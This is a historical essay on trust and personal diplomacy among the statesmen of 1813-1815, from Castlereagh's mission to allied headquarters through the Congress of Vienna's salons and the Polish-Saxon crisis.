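Even conversation was not always easy. Thellier notes that Hardenberg was almost completely deaf and relied on Wilhelm von Humboldt, the scholar and diplomat who had founded the University of Berlin. Thellier quotes a description of Humboldt as aggressive and blunt. Much of the work was done on paper, and Baigorri-Jalon describes translation at the congress as far more important than interpreting. The leading translator was Friedrich von Gentz, Metternich's closest assistant, who also worked for Castlereagh. Gentz complained in his diary that the negotiators could have avoided many difficulties and misunderstandings by leaving matters to him. Translators tend to think this, but he would hardly have written it if the negotiators had understood one another perfectly.

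The Germans among the delegates dealt with one another in German. The act that founded the German Confederation was in German, and the powers annexed it to the Final Act both in the original and in a French translation (Article 64).

The powers were also careful about what their use of French implied. In Article 120 they observed that every copy of the treaty was in French and declared that this "shall not be construed into a precedent for the future". Each power kept the right to use whatever language it had used before. The table of contents in a French edition digitised by the Wienbibliothek, Vienna's city library, lists the article as an "article de réserve". The earlier treaties that ended the War of the Austrian Succession in 1748 and the Seven Years' War in 1763 had similar clauses.

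The British meant the reservation seriously. For a time, according to The Spectator, they sent notes in English with a French translation, and then Lord Palmerston, foreign secretary for much of the period from 1830 to 1851, insisted on the right to use English. By Bismarck's time, the choice of language had become a source of dispute. He ignored notes in Russian from the tsar's envoy and apparently made him write in French.

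### Honour, presents and opened letters

The code of honour covered what one gentleman owed another. He had to keep his word, pay his gambling debts, and demand satisfaction from anyone who called him a liar, if necessary in a duel with pistols.

The gentleman's word had practical uses, including in the treatment of prisoners. A captured officer could live more or less freely in an ordinary town if he gave his word not to escape. The arrangement depended on his own side treating a runaway as disgraced, and that began to fail during the Napoleonic Wars. Charles Lefebvre-Desnouettes, a French cavalry general whom the British captured in Spain, broke his word and fled from Cheltenham in 1812. Napoleon gave him back his command in the Imperial Guard. Hardin's point about punishment in small societies applies here, because once Napoleon was willing to reward an officer for escaping, the British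 had less reason to trust a French officer's word.

Honourable conduct could also start a conversation between enemies. In February 1806 a Frenchman came to Charles James Fox, the new British foreign secretary, and offered to assassinate Napoleon. Fox had the man detained and wrote to warn Talleyrand, then Napoleon's foreign minister. Talleyrand replied warmly, and the exchange led to peace talks. Nobody doubted Fox's good faith, but the talks failed within the year because the two governments could not agree on terms, including the future of Sicily.

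A shared code did not make colleagues get along, either. Napoleon & Empire's *Biography of Robert Stewart Castlereagh* records that in 1809 Castlereagh fought a pistol duel with George Canning, the foreign secretary in the same government, and shot him in the thigh. Canning had been scheming to have Castlereagh removed from the War Office while working with him as though nothing were wrong. At Vienna, the tsar reportedly wanted to duel Metternich.

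The gentleman's code did not make it dishonourable for a government to read other people's post. The Austrian office that opened diplomatic letters was famous for its speed. According to an old story, a British ambassador once complained to Kaunitz that he had received the copies instead of the originals, and Kaunitz replied, "How clumsy these people are." The British Post Office opened foreign diplomats' letters until 1844. A man could therefore dine with a colleague, give him his word sincerely, and read his letters the next morning. The trust between these statesmen, where it existed, covered particular promises, and they checked nearly everything else.

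Ministers who concluded a treaty exchanged presents, often a snuffbox set with diamonds, and nobody thought it improper. Less formal payments were also common. The realist theorist Hans Morgenthau collected examples in *Politics Among Nations* (1948). After Hardenberg signed the Peace of Basel in 1795, which took Prussia out of the war with revolutionary France, the French government gave him valuables worth 30,000 francs, and he complained that it was too little. In 1801 the ruler of Baden spent 500,000 francs on diplomatic presents. He had planned to give Talleyrand 100,000 of it, but raised the sum to 150,000 when he learned what Talleyrand had received from Prussia.

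Talleyrand was exceptionally corrupt. In 1797 his agents asked three American envoys for a bribe of about £50,000 before he would negotiate, and the Americans made the demand public. In 1810, while he was secretly passing information to Russia, he asked Alexander for 1.5 million francs, and the tsar politely refused. Several of the men at Vienna, including Nesselrode, who had been his Russian contact in Paris, had therefore known him for years as somebody who sold secrets. They still found him useful and could work with him without trusting his character.

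It is hard to show that money changed anyone's policy in 1814. Gentz noted in his diary in December 1814 that Talleyrand had given him 24,000 florins on behalf of Louis XVIII. However, Gentz had already come to believe that Austria and France should stand together against Prussia and Russia, so the French may have been rewarding an opinion he held anyway. King Ferdinand of Naples made Talleyrand a duke in 1815 and Metternich a duke in 1818. But France had wanted Ferdinand back on his throne all along, and Austria turned against his rival, Murat, when Murat attacked it.

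By Thellier's account, Metternich learned from his dealings with the earlier coalitions against Napoleon that a promise had little value unless a firm resolution based on interest stood behind it. The code of honour could do little about that problem, because a minister could pledge his own conduct as a gentleman, but his sovereign decided what the state would do.

### Morgenthau's aristocratic society

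Morgenthau nonetheless thought, surprisingly for a realist, that this world had restrained its rulers, and he included the bribes in his argument.

In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, he argued, a small, cohesive group of aristocrats ran foreign policy. Family ties, the French language and a common way of life kept them in constant contact across frontiers, and they agreed on what a gentleman could and could not do to another gentleman. They competed for power like players in a game, who can lose without wanting to abolish it. An ambassador felt more at home at a foreign court than among his own country's peasants. He might also change employers. As late as 1862, the tsar asked Bismarck, who was about to leave his post as Prussia's envoy in St Petersburg, whether he would like to enter Russian service.

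On this account, both conscience and money encouraged restraint. A prince made his own decisions and answered for them by name to people whose good opinion he valued, so a moral rule could bind a particular person. A diplomat who expected a handsome present when a treaty was signed had a reason to reach agreement, and he was unlikely to be a fanatic for the state that happened to employ him. Morgenthau thought this commercial attitude softened international conflicts and kept ambitions within narrow limits.

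This aristocratic society broke up as elected politicians and responsible officials replaced aristocrats, and governments came to draw their standards from their own nations. In the passage reproduced in *On Morgenthau and International Society* (2024), Morgenthau describes a French foreign minister who now has much less in common with his counterpart in Berlin than with the French nation. Lang, in *Phronesis, Morgenthau and Diplomacy*, sees in this a "nostalgia for a different, aristocratic morality" held by leaders who knew the rules of the game and hesitated to break them.

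The mechanism is believable in places. A man who must face the same forty families for the rest of his life has reasons to behave well that a passing official lacks, and in the worked example, a high chance of meeting again makes cheating less worthwhile. The point about bribes is weaker, because a present on signature rewards signing any treaty, including an alliance for the next war. It also gives a government reason to doubt its own ambassador and discount the promises he relays, since he may have been paid to believe them.

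### The same class at war

The main problem with Morgenthau's argument is its chronology. He says aristocratic society was strongest in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries and was breaking up in the nineteenth, but great-power wars became rarer as it weakened.

Eighteenth-century diplomats, like the Vienna statesmen, were noblemen who spoke French, married across frontiers, changed employers and gave one another snuffboxes, but their states still fought repeatedly. They went to war over the Spanish succession from 1701, the Polish succession from 1733 and the Austrian succession from 1740. The Seven Years' War began in 1756, and in 1778 France joined the American rebels against Britain, followed by Spain in 1779. Paul Schroeder has estimated that, relative to population, Europe lost seven or eight times as many people in battle in the eighteenth century as in the century after 1815.

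Frederick II of Prussia was as much at home in the shared aristocratic culture as any ruler. He wrote in French, corresponded with Voltaire and in 1740 published a book against Machiavelli on the duties of an honest prince. That December he invaded the Austrian province of Silesia, though his father had recognised Maria Theresa's right to inherit it. Her advisers knew Frederick's class, language and stated principles, but this knowledge would not have helped them predict the invasion. In 1772 Austria, Prussia and Russia, whose courts all shared this culture, took large parts of Poland by agreement.

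If these ties were much the same before and after 1815, they alone cannot explain why the wars stopped. They also did not prevent war after 1853, when counts and princes still ran most of Europe's embassies and wrote to one another in French. The great powers fought in the Crimea, in Italy in 1859, in Germany in 1866 and in France in 1870.

Morgenthau can be partly defended, because he claimed only that aristocratic society limited what states tried to do to one another. Maria Theresa did keep her throne, even though she lost Silesia. Prussia survived the Seven Years' War, but it was very nearly destroyed. Frederick was saved by the death of the Empress Elizabeth in January 1762, because her successor, Peter III, admired him and changed sides. This is a very strong case of personal feeling altering policy, but it depended on who happened to inherit a throne.

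A better reply is that the Revolution and twenty years of war gave the old ties a new use. Because these ties had existed for so long, they don't explain why the statesmen cooperated when they did, but they may help explain why they succeeded. *The Congress of Vienna, 1814-1815: Diplomacy, Political Culture and Sociability*, a review article on books about the congress, describes two historians whose work supports a similar view. Mark Jarrett lists the experiences the negotiators shared, which included the Revolution and survival under Napoleon as well as aristocratic birth. Schroeder argues that the decision-makers were learning new rules in these years, based on mutual restraint and negotiation.

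The statesmen's biographies support Jarrett. Metternich's family had lost its lands, and Talleyrand had lived in exile. Napoleon had made Hardenberg's dismissal a condition of peace in 1807. Castlereagh was helping to put down a rebellion in Ireland in 1798 when French troops landed to support it, and Alexander was tsar when Moscow burned in 1812. Eighteenth-century diplomats had risked losing a province or a pension, but these men had seen whole states and noble orders disappear. That experience very likely changed what they wanted from one another.

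But this reply is hard to reconcile with the 1790s. By 1793 the courts of Europe had the same ties, and they also had reason to fear a revolution that had just executed a king and a queen. If aristocratic solidarity needed only fear of revolution, it should have appeared then. Instead Prussia and Russia took more of Poland during the war with France, and Austria joined them in the final partition. Hardenberg signed the treaty at Basel by which Prussia left the coalition. Alexander came to terms with Napoleon at Tilsit in 1807, and in 1810 Metternich helped arrange Napoleon's marriage to an Austrian archduchess. Austria, Prussia and Russia had each made a separate bargain with France, and each knew that the other two had done so.

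The danger had therefore existed for two decades before the powers cooperated reliably. The difference by 1813 was that every separate bargain had failed, which was a lesson about interests. A republican government of shopkeepers could have learned it from the same defeats. The old ties may have helped the ministers act on it faster, since they could meet, talk and draft without first having to learn about one another's world. That contribution is real but much smaller than the one Thellier has in mind, and it comes more from easy communication than from trust. To justify giving personal trust a larger role, one would have to find a minister who took a risk on a particular colleague that he would not have taken on an equally well-bred stranger.

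## Allied headquarters, salons and private letters

The allied headquarters of 1813 and 1814 are the place to look for a risk of that kind. From the autumn campaign in Germany until the fall of Paris, the tsar, the Austrian emperor and the king of Prussia travelled with their armies and took their ministers along. For months the men who made policy for three of the four allied powers lodged in the same small towns.

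Britain's ambassadors lived among the allies at headquarters, but the allies still did not confide in them. In June 1813 Austria, Prussia and Russia agreed at Reichenbach that Austria would enter the war if Napoleon refused their terms, and they hid the treaty from the British. In November the allies offered Napoleon the Rhine as a frontier. Lord Aberdeen, one of the ambassadors, took part in the meeting, yet the offer left out conditions that Castlereagh thought essential. Castlereagh had also sent out a draft treaty of alliance in September, but nobody had signed it by Christmas. The cabinet then decided to send him in person.

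### Basle and Langres

Castlereagh reached Basle on 18 January 1814. Tsar Alexander had asked him not to talk business with any minister, even a Russian one, until the two had met. Alexander had to leave before Castlereagh arrived, so he left a message asking him to keep an open mind. The British ambassador to Russia warned Castlereagh, "Everybody wishes to canvass you."

In letters to Liverpool, which Webster (1921) printed in *British Diplomacy 1813-1815*, Castlereagh described spending several hours over two days with Hardenberg and the Austrians Metternich and Count Stadion. He learned that the Austrians were holding back because they had heard a rumour that Alexander wanted to put Bernadotte, the French marshal who had become crown prince of Sweden, on the throne of France. Castlereagh believed that their army would not go much farther towards Paris until the tsar disowned the idea.

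Castlereagh went back to Metternich and discussed the possible rulers of France with him. He argued that Bernadotte would look like Russia's man and a regency would look like Austria's, which left Napoleon or the Bourbons. Metternich agreed. Castlereagh then had Pozzo di Borgo tell the tsar that the rumour had reached him and made him uneasy. When Castlereagh and Alexander met at Langres, the tsar raised the subject himself, as Castlereagh had hoped, and denied having any such plan. But he spoke so coldly of the Bourbons that Castlereagh was only partly reassured.

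Castlereagh noticed within days that when ministers talked privately, two at a time, their disagreements became exaggerated when retold. He wrote that he was "extremely anxious for a discussion face to face", and at his suggestion the ministers of all four powers met on 29 January. In one meeting they agreed to keep the armies moving, to open talks at Châtillon with Napoleon's envoy, Caulaincourt, and to demand that France return roughly to its old frontiers instead of the Rhine frontier they had offered in November.

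### Troyes and Chaumont

The talks at Châtillon opened on 5 February, and four days later the tsar suspended them without consulting his allies. He now meant to enter Paris first and let an assembly of prominent Frenchmen choose their ruler. Castlereagh followed him to Troyes and argued with him in two long interviews. He asked how long Alexander would keep an army in France to fight for a Bourbon against Napoleon. The tsar replied that people in England seemed to see the question differently.

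He had this from a private letter in which Count Lieven, the Russian ambassador in London, told Nesselrode that the Prince Regent and Liverpool wanted the Bourbons restored. Castlereagh heard about the letter from Metternich, then from Hardenberg, then from the Hanoverian envoy, before anyone showed it to him. According to Webster, Lieven was right about the Regent and several members of the cabinet, but he should not have reported their conversation. What they said was not British policy, and reporting it undercut the one British minister with the power to negotiate. Castlereagh complained that foreign courts habitually worked through "double and contradictory channels". He sent an aide to London, and on 5 March he was at last able to show the tsar a letter of support from Liverpool.

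Napoleon had meanwhile beaten several allied corps within a few days, and the Austrian commander, Prince Schwarzenberg, proposed an armistice. On 18 February Castlereagh wrote Metternich a furious letter against lowering the terms. Two days later he left for headquarters to repeat his objections in person, since letters were slow and easy to ignore. Letters home were even slower, and the reply to his dispatch of 16 February was dated 27 February and still had to travel back.

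Close quarters had not made these men trust one another. In January one of the monarchs told Castlereagh at their first interview that he had no confidence in his own minister and still less in his ally's. By 26 February Castlereagh was worn out with the Austrians and Russians, who were blaming each other for the retreat. He found Alexander suspicious and undecided. He thought Metternich a born temporiser, though better at getting business done than anyone else at headquarters. He believed Austria and Russia stayed firm only because they knew that "without Great Britain the peace cannot be made".

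The four ministers signed the Treaty of Chaumont on 9 March at a whist table, and agreed that no card party had ever played for such stakes. Castlereagh had removed Tsar Alexander's main objection to the September draft by limiting the promise of mutual defence to territory in Europe. Alexander in turn insisted that Britain take on the same military duties as the rest. Each power would keep 150,000 men in the field, and Britain would also pay five million pounds. After the peace, they would defend one another against France for twenty years, with at least 60,000 men each.

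Castlereagh got in seven weeks what his ambassadors had failed to get in four months. His presence helped, because he could find out what each man objected to and redraft accordingly. But he also had the authority to spend five million pounds, which the ambassadors had lacked. He took one clear risk with his own cabinet, by promising slightly more money than his instructions allowed. He didn't rely on any colleague's character. The treaty specified how many soldiers each ally had to provide, as one would expect from people who were unwilling to rely on one another's character.

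### From a private talk to a treaty article

The ministers kept the habits of headquarters when they moved to Vienna. According to Webster, Metternich received his British, Prussian and Russian colleagues for an informal conference on most mornings until January, and for part of that time the three monarchs met in the afternoon to go over what their ministers had said. The ministers settled the large questions in constant private interviews between these meetings. When the powers exchanged a paper on Poland or Saxony, Castlereagh almost always called on someone beforehand to prepare the way or afterwards to smooth things over.

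In January 1815 the deadlock over those two countries brought France into the inner group, which became the Committee of Five. After that a territorial question usually went through these steps:

1. Castlereagh, or another minister, visited the sovereigns and ministers concerned one by one, with population figures from a statistical committee, until they accepted a division.
2. The Committee of Five adopted the division formally and entered it in its minutes.
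3. Officials turned the minutes into draft articles.
4. The larger Committee of Eight, made up of the powers that had signed the First Peace of Paris, received the finished treaty for signature.

The Five met forty-one times and the Eight nine times over the same period, so most delegates at Vienna became involved in decisions only after others had made them.

Friedrich von Gentz kept the minutes of the Eight and called himself First Secretary of the Congress. In March 1815 the committees named three men to draft the final treaty. One fell ill and Napoleon's return left another, a Frenchman, too upset to work, so Gentz drew up the plan alone. He was also writing long private reports on European politics for the prince of Wallachia, an Ottoman vassal who paid him for them. His colleagues evidently found this tolerable, but two delegates watched over his drafting. Before the signing, one of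 them, Lord Clancarty of Britain, kept everyone waiting until midnight while he reread the whole treaty, and the others barely hid their jeers.

An understanding reached in conversation could also fail to become a treaty, even between men with real power. Just before he left Vienna, Castlereagh proposed to Tsar Alexander that the powers publicly promise to defend the new settlement, by force if necessary. Alexander was delighted. Gentz wrote a declaration, and Castlereagh told British diplomats to expect a general guarantee. He wanted it to protect the Ottoman Empire too, and Alexander agreed on condition that Russia's disputes with the Turks were settled first. The Ottoman government refused. Then Napoleon landed in France, and when the Russians later revived the idea, Britain and Austria opposed it and nothing came of it.

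### The salons

A salon was a regular gathering in a private house, usually led by a woman, where guests talked politics informally. Salons gave people who sat on no committee a way to reach those who did. Glenda Sluga, a historian of international politics, argues in Eurozine's *Women at the Congress of Vienna* that historians have treated the hostesses as mistresses and ignored their political role.

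Sluga's strongest example predates the congress. In June 1813, while Austria was deciding whether to join the war, allied ministers met at Ratiborschitz, the Bohemian country house of Wilhelmina, Duchess of Sagan. Nesselrode remembered the talks as among the stormiest he ever attended. The duchess hated Napoleon and was beginning an affair with Metternich, and Sluga believes she influenced his move from appeasing France to fighting it. She may have, but the house also lay conveniently between the Austrian emperor's quarters and allied headquarters, and Austria declared war in August after Napoleon had let the negotiations fail. Metternich said he did not want her advice. When she later appealed to him about the wounded soldiers crowding the streets of Prague, he replied, "I expect at least to be obeyed in politics."

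The affair lasted until the autumn of 1814 and produced some six hundred letters, according to History News Network. Few political friendships of the period are so well documented. The letters are excellent evidence that Metternich was in love, but much weaker evidence that the affair changed what Austria did.

At Vienna the duchess lived next door to Princess Katharina Bagration, a Russian general's widow and another of Metternich's former lovers. Russian diplomats gathered at the princess's home, and both women sought favours from the tsar. The duchess opposed a German federation under Prussian leadership because she saw it as a threat to her rights in Sagan.

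Fanny von Arnstein, a Jewish banker's wife, drew a largely Prussian company to her salon. Police agents reported that she was working for Prussia and for the Jews. On Jewish rights, at least, the Prussian delegates needed no persuading, since Prussia had made its Jews citizens in 1812. Any influence her salon had was therefore mostly over people who already agreed with her. Bavaria, Württemberg and several of the free cities opposed Jewish rights, and they largely succeeded. The congress left the matter to the new German Confederation and its member states, and Frankfurt, Lübeck and Bremen soon brought in restrictions.

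Diplomats missed the salons when they had none. In 1817 Frederick Lamb, an English diplomat, wrote from Frankfurt that negotiations there had stalled because no women were opening their houses to guests. Lamb had been the Duchess of Sagan's lover at Vienna and may have had other reasons for missing such company, but he was describing a practical problem he saw firsthand.

### The police reports

Historians know a great deal about these evenings because the Austrian police spied on them. For the congress, Baron Hager, head of the secret police, recruited new agents at every level of society, including volunteers of the highest rank. Webster records that servants collected the contents of diplomats' wastepaper baskets. The police also routinely opened the ordinary post, so diplomats with something to hide wrote in cipher or spoke in person.

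Guests also spied on one another for their own governments. *A Peace Congress of Intrigue (Vienna, 1815)* (Freksa, 1919) includes memoirs by Countess Bernstorff, whose husband represented Denmark. She recalled that in the early weeks people seemed to use friendly relations "only for the purpose of investigation". She wrote this twenty-three years later, but she had no obvious motive to make the guests look worse than they were.

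The agents' reports are poor evidence of influence. In some, Princess Bagration urges the tsar to give Saxony to Prussia, but in other sources she sides with Saxony. Informers called both women Russian agents, yet when Napoleon escaped from Elba, the princess was suspected of being a Bonapartist. Agents had to fill their reports, and, as Sluga points out, many of them assumed that a woman in politics was scheming.

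### How much social life changed

Brian Vick's 2014 history of the congress makes the broadest case that all this mattered. He calls it "influence politics" and includes the press, religious movements, concerts and public festivals as well as salons. In his view, this wider society supplied the ideas and motives statesmen worked with. The Times Higher Education review *The Congress of Vienna* singles out his chapter on salon networks, which examines how women helped to form and spread opinion. Sluga's claim is narrower. Her History Today article *Sexual Congress* discusses exceptional women whose money or title gave them influence, and in her *Eurozine* essay she accepts that women took part "even if not always in ways that determined the immediate political outcomes".

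Jonathan Kwan, whose review article covers Vick's book and others, admires this work but warns that its conclusions can only be "tentative, suggestive and provisional", because direct links between social life and decisions are hard to document. Comparing two cases shows that he is right.

The link between private talks and allied decisions is well documented for the French frontier. Castlereagh reported from Basle on 22 January 1814 that he had told Metternich and Hardenberg privately that the allies could now hold France to its old limits. A week later he reported putting the same argument to the council at Langres, where Metternich accepted it. He was describing his own success, but the official minutes record the same decisions. He learned from the private talk how far Metternich might go, but his argument rested on the allies' victories since November, which accounted for much of its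 success.

In Geneva's case, the link between social contact and diplomatic results is only inferred. Anna Eynard, the young niece of the city's envoy, took on the delegation's social duties after another delegate's wife fell ill. She raised Geneva's claims with the king of Prussia at a party and with British delegates whenever she could, and Castlereagh asked her to dance a polonaise. Geneva gained territory at the congress, and some Swiss accounts credit her with winning over the British. However, a committee on Swiss affairs was formally handling the question, and Britain already had good reasons to want a stronger Switzerland on the French border. Her husband does not mention her part in his diary. This omission may reflect his outlook more than her role, but it means the claim rests on her own diary and Swiss tradition.

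Vick's approach works better for questions in which no great power had much at stake. Sir Sidney Smith, a British admiral, came to Vienna to campaign against the North African corsairs who enslaved Christian captives. He gave parties, lobbied in the salons and wrote memoranda. The congress never took the matter up officially, but in 1816 a British fleet bombarded Algiers. Kwan reports the argument that publicity at Vienna helped build agreement to act. This is also an inference, but a safer one, because Smith had less opposition to overcome.

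### The ambassadors' conference in Paris

After the Second Peace of Paris the allies set up a much more businesslike channel. Their four ambassadors in Paris met regularly to supervise the treaty, discussing the occupation, the indemnity and the stability of the French government. They kept minutes and worked closely with the Duke of Wellington, who commanded the occupying army. The conference lasted until the occupation ended in 1818.

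The Dutch historian Beatrice de Graaf tells its story in *Fighting Terror after Napoleon* (2020). She argues that Europeans developed a common "security culture" after 1815, and that the ambassadors did much to create it by dealing with shared dangers week after week. On this view, cooperation came largely from practice. Ambassadors who had to agree on an answer to the French government every few days learned what the others would accept, whether or not they liked one another.

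Through the conference, the allies withdrew 30,000 men in 1817 and agreed by the following spring on a fixed sum for the private claims against France. But the ambassadors' understanding of one another could not have ended the occupation by itself, because France had to find the money. A study that Kwan summarises gives much of the credit for the final arrangements to careful preparation, Wellington's sympathetic attitude, the advice of the banker Alexander Baring and the willingness of London banks to take part.

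Personal trust between statesmen from two of the five powers could make the others suspicious. The French prime minister, the Duke of Richelieu, had spent years in exile governing Odessa for Tsar Alexander, who thought highly of him. He was also on good terms with the Russian ambassador, Pozzo di Borgo. These ties helped France but worried the British and Austrians, who feared that Russia was acquiring a client.

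### Metternich and Dorothea Lieven

The most famous private channel of the period began as the conference at Aix-la-Chapelle was closing in the autumn of 1818, when Metternich started an affair with Dorothea Lieven. Her husband, who had caused Castlereagh such trouble four years earlier, was still Russia's ambassador in London. Metternich and Lieven met only a few more times, including at Hanover in 1821, but wrote constantly until 1826. Their letters went through the Austrian embassy to keep them out of the ordinary post.

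Lieven knew Castlereagh and Wellington well and saw a great deal of George IV. She told Metternich what they said and what she thought of their health, tempers and prospects, which gave him a fuller picture of the people who governed Britain than any official dispatch could have. Sluga counts her among the few women who kept a place in diplomacy after the congress, and notes that society accepted such women only while they were attached to an important man.

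The effect of the letters is less clear. They helped Metternich judge how to approach a British minister, but her gossip could not make the British share his aims. He also had to remember that her husband served Russia. Her friendship with Metternich did Russia no harm while Austria and Russia broadly agreed, but in the mid-1820s the two empires fell out over the Greek revolt against the Ottomans. By her own account, when she visited St Petersburg in 1825, Nesselrode asked her to let George Canning, Castlereagh's successor, know that Russia would welcome a British approach on Greece. The following April, Britain and Russia signed an agreement on Greece that left Austria out.

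Lieven's correspondence with Metternich ended the same year, partly because of distance and his interest in other women. The timing also fits Hardin's idea that people trust those who have a reason to look after their interests, since by 1826 she was helping Metternich's opponents.

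## The Polish-Saxon crisis of 1814 and 1815

Most of the personal ties among the Vienna statesmen already existed in the autumn of 1814, when a quarrel over Poland and Saxony first seriously tested them. The ministers of Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia had just won a war together and met almost daily, but by the end of December they were preparing for a possible war with one another.

### What the powers wanted

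Russian troops held the Duchy of Warsaw, which Napoleon had made largely out of Polish land that Prussia and Austria had taken in the partitions. Tsar Alexander wanted to keep nearly all of it as a kingdom of Poland, with its own constitution and himself as king.

Prussia would then need land elsewhere. Russia had secretly promised in the Treaty of Kalisch of February 1813 to restore Prussia to its 1805 position. The Prussians proposed to make up the loss by taking the whole kingdom of Saxony, whose king, Frederick Augustus, had stayed allied with Napoleon too long and was now a prisoner.

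Austria objected mainly on military grounds. With the Russians in Cracow and the Prussians in Dresden, Austria would be exposed on two frontiers, and Prussia would control the passes into Bohemia. Castlereagh reported that many Austrian officers, and some ministers, would rather risk war, alongside whatever allies they could find, than accept this.

Britain had no territory at stake in either country. Castlereagh wanted central Europe to be strong enough to hold off both France and Russia, so he favoured a large Prussia allied with Austria. He was willing to let Prussia have Saxony if that helped push the Russian frontier back. His colleagues in London would have preferred to leave Poland alone.

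France cared more about Saxony. Talleyrand argued that the allies had no right to depose a legitimate king, and Frederick Augustus was also Louis XVIII's cousin. Castlereagh thought it unreasonable of France to obstruct German unity out of sentiment for the Saxon king, or to build up a French party among the smaller German states.

### Castlereagh and the tsar

Castlereagh began by arguing with Alexander in person at the end of September. According to his dispatches, which Webster printed, the tsar said that he was acting from moral duty to the Poles, not ambition, and that he would give his neighbours every security for their own provinces. Castlereagh replied that a Polish kingdom next door would make the five million Poles under Austrian and Prussian rule restless, and that even if Alexander's personal authority held the arrangement together, a successor would probably destroy it. He said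 Britain would gladly see a truly independent Poland, but Alexander admitted that he would not give up enough Russian land to create one.

In a second interview, in October, Castlereagh asked the tsar how his duty to the Poles on one side of his proposed frontier differed from his duty to those on the other. Alexander fell back on his possession of the duchy. He liked to say that he had conquered it and had 480,000 men to guard it.

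Few ministers can have spoken as plainly to a foreign monarch as Castlereagh did to Alexander. The tsar lost his temper with Metternich, Hardenberg and Talleyrand that autumn, but Webster found that he always treated Castlereagh with the greatest courtesy. This did not change the Polish frontier. By 25 November Castlereagh expected nothing from the tsar's friendship for his allies or his sense of justice, but he wrote to Liverpool, "I still hope for something from his fears."

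Castlereagh had already tried to unite Austria and Prussia against Alexander. Hardenberg told him that Prussia could not risk losing Russia's favour while Saxony was in doubt, but would join Austria in resisting Russia if Austria and Britain promised Saxony to Prussia. Castlereagh agreed on 11 October. Metternich agreed on 22 October, on condition that they succeeded in resisting Russia over Poland.

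Castlereagh then drafted a plan. Austria and Prussia would offer the tsar a choice between an independent Poland, with the borders of either 1772 or 1791, and a new partition with the Vistula as the Russian frontier. If he refused both, they would bring the dispute before the whole congress. Nobody seriously expected an independent Poland, but the offer would show that Russia was the obstacle.

The two ministers put their demands to Alexander while the three continental monarchs were visiting Buda at the end of October. Castlereagh had stayed behind in Vienna, which Webster considers a fatal mistake. The tsar furiously attacked Metternich and Hardenberg in front of their own sovereigns. The Austrian emperor stood firm, but Frederick William of Prussia gave way at once, although he had told Castlereagh that he disliked the Polish scheme. Hardenberg could no longer carry out his side of the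 bargain. Castlereagh always believed that the plan would have worked but for the king.

### The confidential letters

Hardenberg tried once more on behalf of both German powers, asking for Thorn and the line of the river Warta for Prussia, and for Cracow and the line of the Nida for Austria. Alexander offered only to turn Thorn and Cracow into free towns, and only if Prussia received all of Saxony. Meanwhile, the Russian commander in Saxony had handed the occupation over to Prussian troops. On 10 December Metternich withdrew his consent to Prussia absorbing the kingdom.

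Hardenberg was so angry that he showed the tsar parts of his confidential correspondence with Metternich about resisting Russia in Poland. He implied that Austria was breaking its word on Saxony because Prussia had refused to join an alliance against Russia.

Alexander went straight to Emperor Francis to complain. Francis said that if his minister had written such a letter, he himself had not known of it. To clear himself, Metternich then showed the tsar all the letters he had written. Castlereagh thought them perfectly fair diplomatic papers. The damaging letters were Hardenberg's, which argued that Alexander's policy would soon ruin him and that the allies could wait a few years and then take what they were owed. However, the papers that reached the tsar included a private note in which Metternich strongly denied some remarks the tsar had reportedly made about Metternich's good faith towards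 Prussia.

The interview was stormy, and Alexander tried without success to have Metternich dismissed. The two men already resented each other as rivals for the same women in the salons. By Metternich's later account, they hardly spoke again until March, when Napoleon's escape brought them together and the tsar embraced Metternich.

Yet on the morning after the interview Alexander was very friendly to Francis. Castlereagh remarked that the climate of Russia was "often the more serene after a good squall". Alexander said he could not give up Cracow, because the Poles would not bear to lose the tombs of their kings, but as proof of his regard he would return the district of Tarnopol, with 400,000 people, which Russia had taken from Austria in 1809.

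Castlereagh believed that the disclosure had done the tsar good, because it proved that Castlereagh had been telling him the truth about his allies' feelings. He thought Alexander would have agreed to a suitable arrangement over Poland if Metternich and Hardenberg had spoken as boldly to his face as they wrote to each other. Castlereagh was defending his own policy, but his complaint points to a weakness in the case for easy communication. Both ministers spoke excellent French and could see Alexander whenever they needed to, but his temper and power gave them good reason to be careful, and they kept their real opinions for their letters.

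Francis decided against personal diplomacy when the next Prussian paper needed an answer. Instead of dealing with it as one sovereign to another, he had Metternich send the reply through Nesselrode.

### The threat of war

Austria and Prussia both asked Castlereagh to mediate, and shortly before Christmas he spent nearly two hours with Hardenberg, Humboldt, Stein and Czartoryski. They wanted to give Prussia all of Saxony and compensate Frederick Augustus with a new state on the left bank of the Rhine. Castlereagh refused because he thought a weak and discontented king there would fall under French influence. But he proposed a committee to settle the disputed population figures, and on Christmas Day he thought the chances of a settlement had greatly improved.

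Formal conferences on Poland and Saxony began a few days later. Metternich and Castlereagh demanded that Talleyrand attend, and the Prussians objected, knowing that he would oppose them. On 31 December Hardenberg said that Prussia could not go on occupying Saxony provisionally. He added that Prussia and Russia would regard a refusal to recognise the annexation as a declaration of war.

Castlereagh called Hardenberg's words an "unheard-of menace" and said it would be better to break up the congress than negotiate under it. Hardenberg softened his words afterwards, but Castlereagh had also heard that the Prussians were preparing their army and fortifying Dresden. The next day he went through a draft treaty of alliance with Metternich and Talleyrand. News had just arrived that Britain had made peace with the United States, which left Britain freer to act in Europe.

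### The secret treaty of 3 January

Austria, Britain and France signed the treaty on 3 January 1815. They agreed to defend one another against attack, on these terms:

- Each would supply 150,000 men, of whom 120,000 were infantry and 30,000 cavalry, within six weeks of a request.
- Britain could send foreign troops instead, or pay £20 a year for each missing infantryman and £30 for each cavalryman.
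- None of the three would make a separate peace.
- The Peace of Paris would continue to govern their frontiers even if war broke out, so France could not use the alliance to win back land.
- They would invite Bavaria, Hanover and the Netherlands to join.

If Britain sent no men, it would owe £3.3 million a year, less than the £5 million it had promised at Chaumont. Castlereagh assured Liverpool that the treaty bound the government to nothing beyond that money.

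Castlereagh had nevertheless disobeyed his orders. On 27 November Lord Bathurst, the secretary for war, had written to him on behalf of the Prince Regent that Britain could not possibly go to war over any of the issues so far discussed at Vienna. Webster calls this the only important official instruction Castlereagh received from the cabinet during the congress, and says he disobeyed it deliberately. On 5 December Castlereagh had asked for guidance in case of war and suggested that Britain and France might act together as armed mediators. In its answer, dated 23 December, the cabinet welcomed closer relations with France but kept the decision on armed mediation for itself. A courier took ten to twelve days to reach Vienna, so this letter can only have arrived at about the time he signed.

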